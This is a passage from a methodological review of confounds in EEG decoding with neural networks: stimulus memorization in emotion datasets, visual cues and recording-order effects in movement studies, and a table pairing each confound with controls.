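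The problem is clearest with the meaningless categories. ADCNN scored more than twice the chance level on them, then fell to chance on new images. A scalp map would probably not have revealed this. The brain's responses to a particular image and to a category of images both involve the visual cortex, so the map could look right in either case.

Emotion decoding has a similar problem, even when the test participants are new. In two common collections of datasets, SEED and FACED, researchers assigned an emotion to each film clip in advance, so a network that can tell which clip someone is watching can work out the label. Xu and Plataniotis (2026) tested three published networks in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* and found that linear probes identified the clip 6 to 15 times as often as chance.

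Some of this is expected, because a network that encodes only the emotion still narrows down the possible clips. FACED has 28 clips covering nine emotions, so a guess based on the emotion alone would be correct about one time in three. Two of the three networks exceeded that, at 36% and 55%, but the third reached only 25%.

Xu and Plataniotis then tested the networks' classifiers on new people watching new clips. Accuracy was 2 to 44 points lower than for new people watching clips from the training data. They consider this drop a lower bound, because the main part of each network was pretrained on data from all the clips.

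The larger drops are less certain. The researchers adjusted them by subtracting the drop they found with shuffled labels, which was often negative. For positive versus negative emotions, this raised the range from 2–21 points to 5–26. The 44-point drop comes from the test with nine emotions, where the classifier had fewer training clips for the emotions it had to recognise in new clips, and this imbalance may explain part of the drop. But even the smaller figures are a reason to doubt claims about which frequency bands carry emotion, since the bands may carry information about the films.

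### Cues and recording time in movement experiments

Movement experiments also have stimuli. In the High-Gamma Dataset, a left arrow always meant the left hand, and the arrow stayed on the screen for the whole trial. A network could in principle decode the visual response to the arrow, which volume conduction spreads to the central electrodes. Keeping the eyes still does not prevent this. One control, suggested by the test with the letter L, is to train the network with one set of cues and test it with another, such as spoken words, while the movements stay the same. If accuracy holds, the network does not depend on the arrows.

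EEG changes slowly during a session, so if all trials of one class are recorded together, a network can also tell the classes apart by when they were recorded. Ravishankar and colleagues point to a handwriting study in which the decoder tended to confuse neighbouring letters of the alphabet, such as f and g, rather than letters with similar shapes. This would make sense if the participants had written the letters in alphabetical order. Schirrmeister and colleagues avoided the problem by mixing the classes, so that each set of four trials contained one of each class.

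| Confound | Band and location it can imitate | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Muscles | Beta and high gamma, strongest at the edge of the scalp | Take the Laplacian and keep only central electrodes; decode from edge electrodes alone |
| Eyes | Slow voltages and gamma near 65 Hz, mainly at the forehead | Keep gaze fixed; decode from eye signals alone; repeat the movement with a different gaze direction |
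| Person | Any band, especially the aperiodic background, at any location | Test on new people; record both labels from each person, or match the groups and test elsewhere |
| Aperiodic background | Lower alpha and beta with higher gamma, at any location | Compare whole spectra; alter peaks and background separately |
| Stimulus or cue | Visual responses and alpha, mainly at the back of the head | Test with new stimuli or cues |
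| Time of recording | Slow changes in any band, at any location | Mix the classes; test on a separate part of the session |
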